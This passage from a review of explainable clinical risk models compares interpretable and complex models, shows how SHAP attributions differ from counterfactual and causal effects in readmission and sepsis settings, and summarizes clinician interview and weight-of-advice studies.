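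Studies that train readable and complex models on the same records find smaller gaps. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) used an additive model with 67 curves to predict which patients at a German university hospital would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. The model's AUROC was 0.680, against 0.665 for gradient-boosted trees with 1,423 features. On American data, the additive model scored 0.760 and the trees 0.772. Both differences are too small to matter much, and neither model was very good. At the German hospital, 57 of every 1,000 discharged patients returned or died within three days, and finding half of them would mean flagging about 257 people.

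For deaths in intensive care, Zhu and colleagues trained their tables on data from one hospital and tested them on data from other hospitals. A 40-variable table had an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.873 for APACHE IVa, an established score that needs 142 variables. Out of 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the table would rank about nine fewer correctly than APACHE IVa. Among patients with sepsis, the table scored slightly higher, at 0.794 compared with 0.781. On data from the training hospital, the most accurate models were random forests with about a million parameters, but Zhu and colleagues describe their tables, which had at most 82 parameters, as comparable.

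Shortening a model may reduce accuracy more than making it additive. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) built an additive model of 714 features that matched the best published neural network on an intensive care mortality task (AUROC 0.872 against 0.870). When they cut the model to 34 features and 34 pairwise interactions so that doctors could review it, the AUROC fell to 0.850.

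### What doctors saw in the curves

In the 2020 study, 12 doctors then reviewed eight of the curves and pair charts after a ten-minute training video. The researchers had chosen four of the eight because they contradicted medical knowledge. The doctors correctly judged 83% of yes-or-no statements about the charts, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Specialists got 89% right and residents 78%. The doctors' median rating of their own understanding was "certain", so some were confident about charts they had misread.

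The doctors hardly agreed on which charts to keep in the model, even when they understood them. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.01. Some doctors accepted most charts and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others wanted only charts that matched what they knew.

In the 2022 readmission study, two senior physicians and the model's developer together reviewed a complete model with 80 curves and five pair charts. The review took four hours, or about three minutes per curve or chart. They found problems with 33 of the 85 and removed 18.

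The team's most useful finding was that the hospital had changed how it measured clotting time. The model had learned to associate certain high values with lower risk, but this pattern came from the old procedure for heart surgery patients and wouldn't apply to new patients. The team removed all five clotting curves, along with a curve for hematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood, because it showed risk rising in a narrow band and falling on both sides. A list of factors for one patient would probably not have revealed either pattern.

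All five pair charts were removed too, even though they ranked as the five most important terms. The doctors could read the charts but couldn't work out what they meant for patients. Removing them didn't reduce accuracy, since adding the pairs had lowered the AUROC from 0.681 to 0.646, and the final model had an AUROC of 0.680.

The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in their review. They kept 15 charts despite finding problems with them, and kept the age curve despite an unexplained peak at 60. They tended to invent medical reasons for a curve's shape without clear evidence. The inspection was meant to catch the algorithm's mistakes, but when a curve was hard to interpret, they were more inclined to trust that the algorithm had found something real.

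### Problems that a readable model still has

A readable model solves the fidelity problem because the explanation is the calculation itself. Correlated inputs are still a problem. The two kidney models that gave the same patient different top factors were both linear, with weights anyone could have read. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) points out that when the parts of an additive model are correlated, no single additive explanation is the right one. In the 2020 study's model, the total score on a coma scale and the scores for its components each had their own curve, so a doctor who read only one curve would misjudge how much consciousness affected the prediction.

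A readable model doesn't remove treatment confounding either, though it makes some of it easier to find. Zhu and colleagues' 15-variable table gives 9 points for being on a ventilator, which anyone can recognize as a treatment. NEWS2 also gives points for a treatment, though fewer. A patient with a saturation of 91% on ordinary air gets 3 points. If a nurse starts oxygen and the saturation rises to 93%, the patient gets 2 points for saturation and 2 for the oxygen, so the total rises from 3 to 4 even though the treatment has helped. This may be sensible, because needing oxygen is a real warning sign, but the table can't show how the patient would have done without oxygen.

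Clinicians' time is also limited. The 2020 study suggests that doctors could validate an additive model once and then use its predictions without checking each one, which would suit a busy ward much better than reading a list at every alert. But the German review took three people four hours, and a hospital would have to repeat it whenever it retrained its model. A one-time review also can't catch a wrong measurement in a patient's record, or stop NEWS2 from alerting repeatedly for a patient whose breathing is always fast.

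Clinicians may not find a inherently readable model easier to understand than a complex model with explanations. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten Italian clinicians predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. One model was a Bayesian network, which shows how the features depend on one another and needs no separate explanation. The clinicians rated it as less understandable and less useful than SHAP values for a complex model, perhaps because their training on it was too short. Two of them worked through the cases aloud, spending an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and between 20 and 30 on the network. The ten clinicians agreed with the predictions 86% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. They answered after seeing every type of explanation,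 so the study can't show whether the readable model made them more or less critical.

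## Do the listed factors tell clinicians what to change?

A list of factors can describe a prediction correctly without helping the clinician much in deciding what to do. Suppose a readmission model predicts a 31% chance that a patient will return to the hospital within 30 days. The baseline is 12%, and five factors account for the other 19 percentage points.

| Factor | Points | What staff can do before discharge |
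|---|---|---|
| Past admissions | 8 | Nothing |
| Age | 4 | Nothing |
| Heart failure | 4 | Treat it, but the diagnosis stays |
| No follow-up visit booked | 2 | Book one |
| Medicines not checked | 1 | Ask a pharmacist to check them |

If the display shows only the top three factors, it includes none that staff can change. The two they can change, the missing visit and the unchecked medicines, rank fourth and fifth and together contribute only 3 of the 19 points.

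Heart failure is a partial exception, because staff can often improve control of the condition. Davidson, Ray and colleagues interviewed 20 surgeons and anesthesiologists in Florida for *Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance* (2025). The clinicians wanted measures of how well heart disease or diabetes was controlled, alongside any history of it. A model that uses only the diagnosis of heart failure would add the same 4 points for a stable patient as for one whose legs are swelling.

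### Why 2 points is not the benefit of a visit

The 2 points listed for having no visit booked compare this patient with the average past patient, so they don't show how much booking a visit would lower the prediction. Suppose the model adds 5 points for anyone without a visit, and 60% of past patients had none. The baseline then includes an average of 3 points for this factor, and this patient gets 5, which is 2 more. If a clerk books a visit, the model removes all 5 points and the prediction falls from 31% to 26%, not to 29% as a discharge planner might conclude from the list. A counterfactual explanation would show the 5-point drop.

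The 5 points still describe only the model. Suppose patients with stable housing are easier to book and less likely to be readmitted, and housing isn't in the record. The next table shows readmission rates for past patients whose recorded data otherwise match this patient's.

| | Visit booked | No visit booked |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted, stable housing | 24% | 25% |
| Readmitted, no stable housing | 34% | 35% |
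| Share with stable housing | 80% | 40% |
| Readmitted, all | 26% | 31% |

Within each housing group, a visit lowers the risk by 1 point. The model has no data on housing, so it learns the 5-point gap in the bottom row. For the same missing visit, the attribution is 2 points, the counterfactual change in the prediction is 5, and the causal effect of booking is 1. A visit can also look harmful even though it helps, if nurses book visits first for the patients they worry about most.

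The causal effect for a patient with data $x$ is

$$\tau(x) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]$$

Here $Y(1)$ is the outcome if staff book the visit and $Y(0)$ is the outcome if they don't, with 1 for a readmission and 0 for none. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient, so researchers have to estimate the difference from a trial or from comparable patients. The model's calculation contains no such comparison. Neither interventional nor conditional Shapley values estimate this difference, because Sarpong and Commey define both as changes in the prediction.

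Changing the prediction is sometimes enough to help someone. A loan applicant benefits from a better score because the bank bases its lending on it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues replaced up to ten of each loan applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they ranked the features with interventional SHAP than with conditional SHAP. But a patient gains nothing from a lower readmission score unless the risk of readmission falls too.

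*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds real-world causes to the calculation, so changing one feature also changes the features it influences. The method requires knowing how the features affect one another, and its result is still a share of the prediction. In the housing example, it would start from the same model and the same misleading 5 points.

Attribution methods can also give the same feature contributions with opposite signs. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divided the combined effect of three features, including cholesterol, using heart disease data on 303 patients. An equal split gave cholesterol +0.0034, while the paper's own method gave it −0.0044. The paper warns that the wrong sign could direct treatment at the wrong target. Both amounts are tiny, though, and neither sign shows what lowering cholesterol would do for the patient.

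### Abnormal values on a deterioration list

Factor lists for deterioration predictions look more useful for choosing a treatment, because most items describe the patient's current state. But the same abnormal value can call for very different responses.

Some values need correcting whatever the cause, such as a dangerously low oxygen saturation. Others are mainly signs of another problem, like the fast pulse of a patient who is bleeding internally. An item may also be listed because staff have already acted. "Delivered oxygen" ranks high when a nurse has turned the oxygen up, and turning it back down would lower the score but endanger the patient. The counterfactual explanation from the 39-clinician study included less delivered oxygen among its changes, which makes sense as a description of a healthier patient but would be dangerous as an instruction.

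The list doesn't distinguish these cases, so the clinician has to examine the patient. The alert may also arrive after the examination. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used Epic's sepsis model. One emergency physician estimated that the model ran three to four hours behind the staff. Two described alerts that came soon after they had diagnosed sepsis and ordered tests and antibiotics. By then, a list of abnormal values only repeats the reasons for treatment that has already started.

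Readmission is almost the reverse. Staff have days to act, but most of the risk comes from the patient's history.

### High risk and large benefit

Hospitals often use readmission scores to decide who gets extra help, without asking which factor to change. Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, did this at 21 hospitals in Northern California. At 6 a.m. on the planned day of discharge, its software calculated the patient's risk of readmission or death. Patients at 25% or above got a bedside visit from a case manager, a phone call within two days, an early appointment with their own doctor, and weekly calls for a month. Those at 45% or above got more frequent calls.

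*A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) used data from about 1.5 million hospital stays to estimate how much the program helped different patients. It compared patients from before and after the program began, using causal forests, which resemble random forests but look for groups that differ in how much the treatment changes the outcome, rather than in the outcome itself. The data mostly described things a case manager could not change, such as each patient's age, recent admissions, chronic illness and laboratory results.

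The estimated benefit was largest for patients with a predicted risk of about 15% to 35% and shrank towards zero at higher risks. For some high-risk patients, the program appeared to make readmission more likely. This might not be harmful, since a case manager who phones a sick patient may rightly send them back to the hospital.

At the 25% threshold, the program covered about 40,000 discharges a year and prevented an estimated 1,246 readmissions. The researchers calculated that it could prevent 2,478 while covering almost the same number of discharges if it selected the 20% of patients at each level of risk with the largest estimated benefit. Their headline figure of nearly four times as many readmissions prevented comes from a version that would treat two and a half times as many patients.

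These estimates come from records, not a trial. No patient below the threshold had been in the program, so the estimates for those patients depend on a strong assumption that patients above it with otherwise similar data are a fair guide. Still, the study shows why a planner can't tell from a score of 31%, or from the factors behind it, how much a patient would gain from help.

### Attaching actions to the score

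Developers can rank modifiable factors separately. *On Understanding the Influence of Controllable Factors with a Feature Attribution Algorithm* (2022) proposes a method for this. Its opening example is a breast cancer prediction in which family history has the largest attribution, 0.36, but only weight, alcohol and smoking can be changed. In the readmission example, such a ranking would put the missing visit first, but the 2 points attributed to it would still not measure the benefit of booking one.

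A commercial tool from Jvion, a company in Georgia, also recommended actions. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues, 2020) describes a six-month pilot of the tool at a Mayo Clinic hospital in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Early each morning, the tool produced a report for every high-risk patient with a risk category, the contributing factors and recommendations to address them. It chose from 26 recommendations, such as a referral to a dietitian, a plan for monitoring weight, or more education before discharge. Staff put a purple dot next to the patient's name on the ward whiteboard and discussed the recommendations at a daily meeting.

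The readmission rate fell to 8.1%, from 11.4% in the same months of the previous year. At three comparison hospitals it fell from 9.3% to 8.8%, a drop 2.8 percentage points smaller. The rate fell from 43% to 34% among high-risk patients and did not change significantly among low-risk patients.

Staff reported that the tool's recommendations were often inappropriate or not useful, and that very different patients got the same ones. Romero-Brufau and colleagues describe the recommendations as basically a standard checklist for most patients. They suspect that the tool helped mainly by picking out patients for the team to discuss, though they acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the recommendations.

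The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Hospitals were not randomly assigned, and other projects at La Crosse may have contributed. The published figures also seem inconsistent. The tool marked 611 of 2,460 hospitalizations as high risk. A 34% readmission rate among those 611 would mean about 208 readmissions, but an 8.1% rate among all 2,460 would mean only about 199. The two rates probably come from different counts of patients.

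The same researchers found a similar pattern in three outpatient clinics with another tool, which identified patients with diabetes at risk of poor blood sugar control and recommended actions. For *A lesson in implementation* (Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues, 2020), they collected 45 staff surveys before the tool was introduced and 38 afterwards. Favorable answers about how well care was coordinated rose from 11 to 21, and unfavorable ones fell from 14 to 3. Staff most often praised the tool for getting the team to talk about patients' needs. They liked its recommendations least, and only 14% of users would have recommended the tool.

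*An AI-driven clinical care pathway to reduce 30-day readmission* reports fewer readmissions among patients with chronic lung disease at Houston Methodist. Patients with a high score on the first day received teaching in the hospital and help with the move home. This study, too, evaluated the score and the extra care together.

Modifiable factors may be more useful in surgery, because surgeons often plan an operation weeks ahead. The physicians in Davidson and colleagues' study, who were looking at a prototype that predicts nine complications, wanted to see how the risk would change if, for instance, the patient's blood sugar were better controlled or the patient quit smoking. Several warned that without factors they could act on, the tool would feel like one more alert.

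A "what if" button on an ordinary risk model would show a counterfactual prediction. For example, changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" would show the risk for people who may never have smoked, which could be much lower than the risk for someone who quit three weeks before the operation. One focus group noticed a related problem, which was that the model had learned only from patients who had surgery and so couldn't show what would happen to a patient who didn't.

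Clinicians' ratings of "actionability" don't necessarily measure whether an explanation tells them what to change. Bergomi and colleagues asked ten clinicians whether each explanation helped them make a proper decision about the case, which meant whether to admit the patient. An explanation could score well on that question without identifying anything the clinician could change.

### Suggesting the next test

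Zhang and colleagues interviewed clinicians, who complained that a sepsis score did not help them decide what to do next. In response, the researchers built SepsisLab, a prototype that suggests which missing laboratory test would most reduce the prediction's uncertainty. This avoids much of the causal problem, because suggesting a lactate test does not require knowing what any treatment would do.

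The model estimates the risk of sepsis four hours ahead. When test results are missing, the software draws plausible values for them many times and runs the model on each set. The standard deviation of the resulting predictions is the uncertainty, $U$. To judge a missing test $i$, the software draws 500 possible results for it. It holds each result fixed, varies the other missing values, and calculates the remaining uncertainty $U_{i,k}$. The suggested test is the one with the largest expected reduction:

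$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(U - U_i), \qquad U_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} U_{i,k}$$

Here $K$ is 500. Suppose the predictions for a patient have a standard deviation of 12 points. If knowing the lactate would reduce this to 5 on average and knowing the white cell count would reduce it to 9, lactate goes to the top of the list. Before ordering a test, the clinician can click on it to see how the predicted risk and its range might change.

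*SepsisLab* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents the underlying algorithm and reports that missing values cause most of the uncertainty at the beginning of a hospital stay, when suggesting laboratory tests should help most. On an American intensive care database, Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.89 with the 9.6% of results that the algorithm selected, and 0.90 with all of them. This is impressive, but because the test used old records, the algorithm could only choose among tests that doctors had already ordered.

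Reducing the model's uncertainty may also leave the treatment decision unchanged. If a test narrows the estimated risk from 50–90% to 65–75%, the doctor would probably treat the patient either way. Sepsis guidelines also already suggest measuring lactate, so a prompt to measure it may add little.

Zhang and colleagues showed the prototype to the same six clinicians in sessions of about 30 minutes, using ten patient cases from the database, five of them with sepsis. All six liked the test suggestions and said they would use them. One physician said, "I will order those labs." Participants also worried about the reliability of a more complex model and about seeing too much information at once. The evaluation did not measure whether anyone ordered better tests or made better diagnoses, and the clinicians may have been inclined to like the prototype because their complaints had shaped its design.

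### Why fixed factors still belong on the list

Hiding age and past admissions to prompt action would probably mislead staff. In the readmission example, the display would explain a 31% risk with only a missing visit and unchecked medicines, which account for 3 of the 19 points above the baseline. Staff would probably overestimate how much arranging the visit and checking the medicines could achieve.

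Clinicians also need the fixed factors to check the prediction. If the 8 points for past admissions come from planned chemotherapy stays, or from another patient's history entered in the wrong record, a nurse who knows the patient can notice this and discount the score. The intensive care nurses and physicians in Barda and colleagues' focus groups found displays of Shapley values useful for this kind of check. The researchers distinguished this purpose from "causability," meaning how well an explanation gives an expert a causal understanding, and did not design their displays for causability.

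Factors that nobody can change may still determine what a patient needs. Heart failure is a reason to arrange weight monitoring at home, and an 88-year-old who lives alone may need a visiting nurse. Fixed factors can also help a team decide whom to discuss first, which was probably the Jvion tool's most useful function. Wong and Khan (2026), in *Operational Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Targeted Intervention System Design in Healthcare*, simulated follow-up for patients with diabetes and found that contacting the 10–20% at highest risk produced about 25–40% of the achievable reduction in readmissions. That supports starting with high-risk patients, but the result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how patients respond, and the Kaiser estimates suggest that the very highest-risk patients may respond least.

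A display could therefore show the reasons for the score separately from possible actions, with the actions based on evidence about treatments and services rather than on the attributions. The patient at 31% might still get a follow-up visit, but the justification would be trials or comparisons of similar patients showing that visits help, rather than the 2 points the model assigned to the lack of one.

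## What do clinicians say they need from an explanation?

Nurses and doctors tell researchers that the explanation of a risk score should include possible actions, factors they recognize, normal ranges, trends, the patient's circumstances and evidence that the model works. They also want to be able to read the whole display in seconds. Some of these requests conflict, and clinicians often disagree with one another.

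### Recognizable factors

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed six intensive care and four emergency clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. They asked the intensive care group to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest they had not suspected. The emergency group imagined software that ranked a patient as high risk although the patient looked well. The clinicians wanted to know which features drove the prediction so they could compare them with their own judgment. They also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients.

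A factor's wording affects whether clinicians recognize it. Barda and colleagues showed 21 nurses and physicians five draft displays of SHAP values for a model that predicts deaths in a children's intensive care unit in Pittsburgh. One feature was labeled "Cr change from min > 0.35", meaning that creatinine had risen by more than 0.35 from its lowest value. The three focus groups asked for plainer words, along with the current value, the lowest value and the exact rise. They also preferred percentages to odds and wanted blood pressure shown as one item instead of several.

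Clinicians can find some features hard to accept even when they are described in plain words. Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant who had worked with CONCERN for one to six months at two hospitals of Mass General Brigham, an American health system. CONCERN predicts deterioration from nurses' records, including what nurses write and how often they measure vital signs. It shows a green, yellow or red circle, which users can click to see the groups of factors behind it. One nurse wrote a note at the end of every shift whether or not anything had happened, and so doubted that the number of notes meant anything. A physician who knew what the model used attributed one misleading yellow circle to staff documenting a lot for unrelated reasons,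 and so had a reason to discount the score.

### Ranges, trends and context

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Each looked at explanations of one prediction, based on seven blood values, that a patient's heart failure was about to worsen. The bars in the SHAP chart don't show whether a value is abnormal, and one nurse said the chart would be complete if it included normal ranges.

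A cardiologist in the same study cared more about change, saying that a risk of 83% meant little but a tenfold rise would be a reason to phone the patient immediately. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* describes similar requests from interviews at the University of Pennsylvania (2022), where six nurses and nine prescribers worked through two invented cases with simulated charts. The clinicians wanted trends in temperature, heart rate and laboratory results. One nurse complained about alerts for every small change in heart rate, since a patient's rate might have reached 120 just from getting out of bed for the first time in two weeks.

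Normal ranges can also mislead. For *Be Really Careful about That*, Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025) showed draft displays of eCART scores to seven physicians and eight nurses with at least five years' experience. One physician said that a heart rate of 84 would be very worrying in a patient whose hemoglobin had fallen from 9 to 6 since the day before, because that much blood loss should raise the heart rate. A display with reference lines would mark 84 as normal. Conversely, participants in Pittsburgh pointed out that a low coma score means little in a sedated and paralyzed patient.

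Clinicians asked to see treatments next to the contributing factors. One physician in Butler and colleagues' study described a doctor who discharged a patient without knowing the patient was on oxygen. The patient's oxygen saturation looked fine, and the screen didn't show the oxygen treatment.

The study's title comes from a physician's warning about color. Record systems already use color and bold type to flag abnormal results. If a new display also used them to show a factor's contribution to the risk score, a clinician under stress could mistake a normal value that raised the score for an abnormal one.

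### Something to do

One prescriber at Pennsylvania often dismissed an existing sepsis pop-up just to clear the screen, because it showed vital signs but no next step. In the CONCERN interviews, some clinicians wanted a rule that linked each score to an action. Others were content if the score gave them a reason to open the chart or visit the patient.

People also disagreed about the value of listing factors that can't be changed. One physician in Butler and colleagues' study saw no use for the chloride result at the bottom of a long list and said of a patient's age, "I'm not going to change her age." But the same physician wanted to know whether a high score came mostly from age or from low blood pressure, because treatment might get the patient through low blood pressure.

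Some clinicians read explanations as treatment advice, which attributions and counterfactuals can't provide. A cardiologist told Haas and colleagues that the SHAP chart would influence medication doses. Another thought the counterfactual explanation showed which treatments to pursue, while a third warned that it might prompt someone to give an inappropriate blood transfusion. Six of the 15 participants at first misread the three alternative scenarios in the counterfactual explanation as measurements over time. At Pennsylvania, a physician said that a predicted risk of death above 30% might make them start antibiotics sooner, although a high risk of death is not evidence of infection.

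Designers who respond to these requests by making every factor look actionable may encourage such mistakes. A physician in Butler and colleagues' study suggested labeling the list as the reason for the score, because without that label the physician would assume the list showed what to worry about.

### Evidence that the model works, in few words

*Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features impact* (2024) reports a study in which 12 clinicians reviewed sepsis-like cases in a simulated health record that included a deterioration score. The clinicians assessed the first case from the clinical data and didn't mention the score until the interviewer asked about it. They were then unsure how to interpret it, and wanted to know what went into it and how it had been tested.

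Clinicians disagree about what evidence they need. Those in Toronto wanted a measure of certainty with each prediction. None of the CONCERN users asked for an accuracy figure, but when the interviewer suggested one, they said it would be helpful. They mostly compared the score with their own view of the patient. Some also wanted published studies, and one physician said colleagues' stories of patients caught in time would "pull like a lot of weight." Such stories leave out false alerts, so they are poor evidence of accuracy.

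For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Eleven of the 14 said their trust would depend on repeated use and on how the predictions turned out. Six cared more about accurate predictions than accurate explanations.

Clinicians want explanations to include evidence, but they also want them to be brief. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and critical care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. All rated transparency as important or very important, and 91% gave high importance to avoiding disruption of their work. In interviews with 11 clinicians, seven preferred a mock alert with a fuller explanation and a link to the study behind it, while two wanted a short message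 with a link. The alert recommended a type of intravenous fluid, so these preferences may not apply to risk scores.

In the German study, seven participants thought the counterfactual table took too long to read. Ten found the shortest explanation, an if-then rule with two blood values, too simple or obvious. The internist said, "I already knew that. I don't need the AI to restate it." Eight participants wanted to combine explanations, for example with the SHAP chart on the screen and the counterfactuals one click away. Combining them would probably satisfy more people, but designers would still have to choose what a clinician sees without clicking.

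### Nurses and physicians

In Pittsburgh, nurses tended to prefer simple, fixed displays that alerted them to changes and helped them justify calling a physician. Physicians preferred displays they could explore and wanted help deciding which patients to see first. At Pennsylvania, prescribers asked for past antibiotics, culture results and any weakness of the immune system, all of which affect the choice of drug. Nurses talked more about the patient's immediate condition and what to tell the prescriber.

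Nurses disagreed about who should get an alert. One at Pennsylvania thought it would be more useful to prescribers, who may not see the patient during a night shift. Another recalled that an earlier alert had required the team to come to the bedside and make a plan.

Schwartz and colleagues found nurses and prescribers largely similar, but only nurses worried about whether they were documenting "correctly" for CONCERN. Some nurses had changed their records, or said they would, to make the score reflect their view of the patient.

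These differences may be smaller or larger than they look. The Pittsburgh focus groups mostly kept the professions separate, so colleagues may have influenced one another's answers, and Butler and colleagues say their sample was too small to compare roles. Experience may matter as much as profession. Participants in the Australian study expected junior staff to need explanations more than senior staff, who might look at them mainly when a prediction surprised them.

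### When the list matches what the clinician expected

Clinicians in nearly all these studies said they trusted a system more when it agreed with them. In the Australian interviews, 12 of 14 said this. At Emory, 84% of those surveyed rated alignment with clinical judgment as highly important. One German cardiologist expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and said on finding it at the top of the SHAP chart, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance."

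A match gives the clinician some information. If the top factor had been irrelevant, the cardiologist would have had good reason to suspect the model or the data. But agreement about which factors matter doesn't show that the prediction is right for this patient, since false alerts can list equally familiar factors.

The German study illustrates the difference because its three explanations all covered the same prediction for the same patient. The table shows how many of the 15 participants gave each response.

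| Response | SHAP chart | Counterfactual table | If-then rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it matched their own judgment | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Positive about what it told them about accuracy | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Positive about its help in judging when to trust predictions | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Ranked it first | 12 | 1 | 2 |

The prediction was equally accurate in every column. Nine clinicians were positive about the chart as a guide to accuracy, even though SHAP values don't show whether a prediction is right. Clinicians were also more positive about accuracy and trust for the explanations that more of them found familiar. But there were only three displays, and they also differed in format and detail, so familiarity may not be the cause. Haas and colleagues cite an earlier warning that SHAP can reinforce confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

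Rahman and colleagues tested disagreement more directly by showing participants two factor lists for the same correct alert. For one patient, the first list began with the vital sign that later set off the hospital's warning system, and the second left it out. Participants generally didn't mind such differences as long as the alert was accurate. On a ward, however, clinicians don't yet know whether the alert is accurate, and the list is supposed to help them find out.

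When a CONCERN score agrees with a nurse, the agreement can be partly circular, because the model uses a worried nurse's extra measurements and notes as signs of risk. A sepsis score has a similar problem when a doctor's own lactate order raises it. One nurse said that a red score could serve as evidence when asking for an intervention, but some of that evidence would be the nurses' own concern. The score could still help by conveying this concern to a physician who hasn't heard it, but the physician can learn less from it if nurses adjust their notes until the score agrees with them.

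A clinician who trusted only lists that matched their own view would also tend to reject the most valuable alerts, those for patients whose decline nobody had suspected. Some clinicians seem open to unexpected results. Four of the Australian participants said that a plausible explanation could reinforce or challenge their view, and several CONCERN users treated an unexpected score as a reason to look again.

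### Who took part, and what they were judging

The interview and focus-group studies had 10 to 21 participants each, and the researchers found many of them through professional contacts. Most of the Toronto clinicians already knew about machine learning in medicine, and some were involved in research on it. Everyone interviewed at Pennsylvania had less than ten years of hospital experience. Researchers often stop interviewing when they no longer hear new themes. This is a reasonable way to find the range of needs in a group, but it can't show how common each need is among clinicians in general, so 12 out of 14 participants doesn't mean 86% of intensive care staff.

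Participants may also have softened their criticism out of politeness. The CONCERN users knew that their interviewer belonged to the team behind the system, and one of the two German interviewers had helped develop the prototype.

Of these studies, only the CONCERN interviews focused on a prediction system that the participants had at work. The others mainly used imagined alerts, simulated records or draft displays, which participants could examine without the time pressure of ward work. The German participants saw a prediction for one patient, from a model that the researchers had built with 173 observations and considered unfit for clinical use.

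Clinicians may also say they want a feature only because an interviewer asked about it. The Toronto researchers asked directly whether the measurements driving a prediction would be useful, and people easily say yes to more information when they give up nothing to get it. The 12 clinicians who used the simulated record could see a score but didn't mention it until someone asked.

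## Do explanations make clinicians understand and follow a risk score more?

An interview can show what clinicians want from an explanation, but not whether the explanation changes their judgment. To measure that, researchers can ask for an estimate before and after showing the model's advice. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the clinician then moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

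Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% risk of deterioration, sees that the model predicts 30%, and raises the estimate to 20%. The weight of advice is (20 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the doctor had stayed at 10% and 1 if the doctor had moved to 30%.

The measure can't be calculated when the doctor and the model agree from the start, because the denominator is zero, so those cases are dropped. An average of 0.5 could mean that every doctor moved halfway to the model's estimate, or that half ignored it and the other half copied it. The measure also leaves out what happened to the patient, so following bad advice scores as highly as following good advice.

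### Advice about blood products

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) used this measure with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about written cases, saw advice from a decision support system, and decided again. The system showed either the result alone, the result with SHAP values, or the result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. Each clinician used all three versions, in varying order.

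| | Result only | With SHAP values | With SHAP values and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, everyone | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows (in advanced training) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents (in specialty training) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Trust, out of 40 | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

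SHAP values alone produced about half of the total increase in weight of advice. Faculty gave the least weight to the result without an explanation, and their weighting changed the most. With the clinical interpretation, the three groups gave the advice almost equal weight. Senior doctors may discount a number without reasons but respond to the reasons when they see them. But there were only 11 faculty and nine fellows, and the increase among fellows could be due to chance.

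The effect also varied by department. In emergency departments, the weight of advice rose from 0.43 with the result alone to 0.83 with the clinical interpretation. In surgical departments it rose from 0.48 to 0.58, an increase that was not statistically significant.

The clinicians did not find the longer displays more complicated. They rated all three forms of the system just under 2 out of 5 for being "unnecessarily complex". But they were taking part in a study, and a nurse or doctor with ten other patients might feel differently about the extra text.

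The clinical interpretation added both medical content and prose, so it is hard to tell why it worked so well. Rago and colleagues, who calculated the replacement figures for the QCancer tool, ran experiments with medical students and members of the public. Participants trusted the replacement figures more than SHAP values and felt they understood them better. But when the researchers took format into account, the only clear advantage was for replacement figures written as text over SHAP values drawn as a chart. Format seems to have mattered more to participants than the calculation. Repeating the blood-product study with the SHAP values written out in sentences, but without medical interpretation, would help separate the effect of prose from that of medical content.

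An increase in weight of advice from 0.50 to 0.73 can change a decision. Suppose a doctor first estimates a patient's risk at 10%, the model predicts 40%, and the doctor would act at 30%. A weight of 0.50 moves the doctor's estimate to 25%, which is too low to act on, while a weight of 0.73 moves it to about 32%, so the doctor acts. Acting helps the patient if the model is right, but leads to unnecessary treatment if the doctor's first estimate was better.

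### What counts as reading a factor list correctly

Clinicians could follow a score more when it comes with an explanation, even if they don't understand the explanation. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) tested understanding directly in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*. They showed 15 nurses and 15 "providers" the results screen of the Sepsis ImmunoScore for real patients, with and without SHAP values. Each clinician completed eight assessments, and the group interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of the 240 (98%). In all 240, the clinicians reported that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm reached its result. All 30 preferred the screen with SHAP values.

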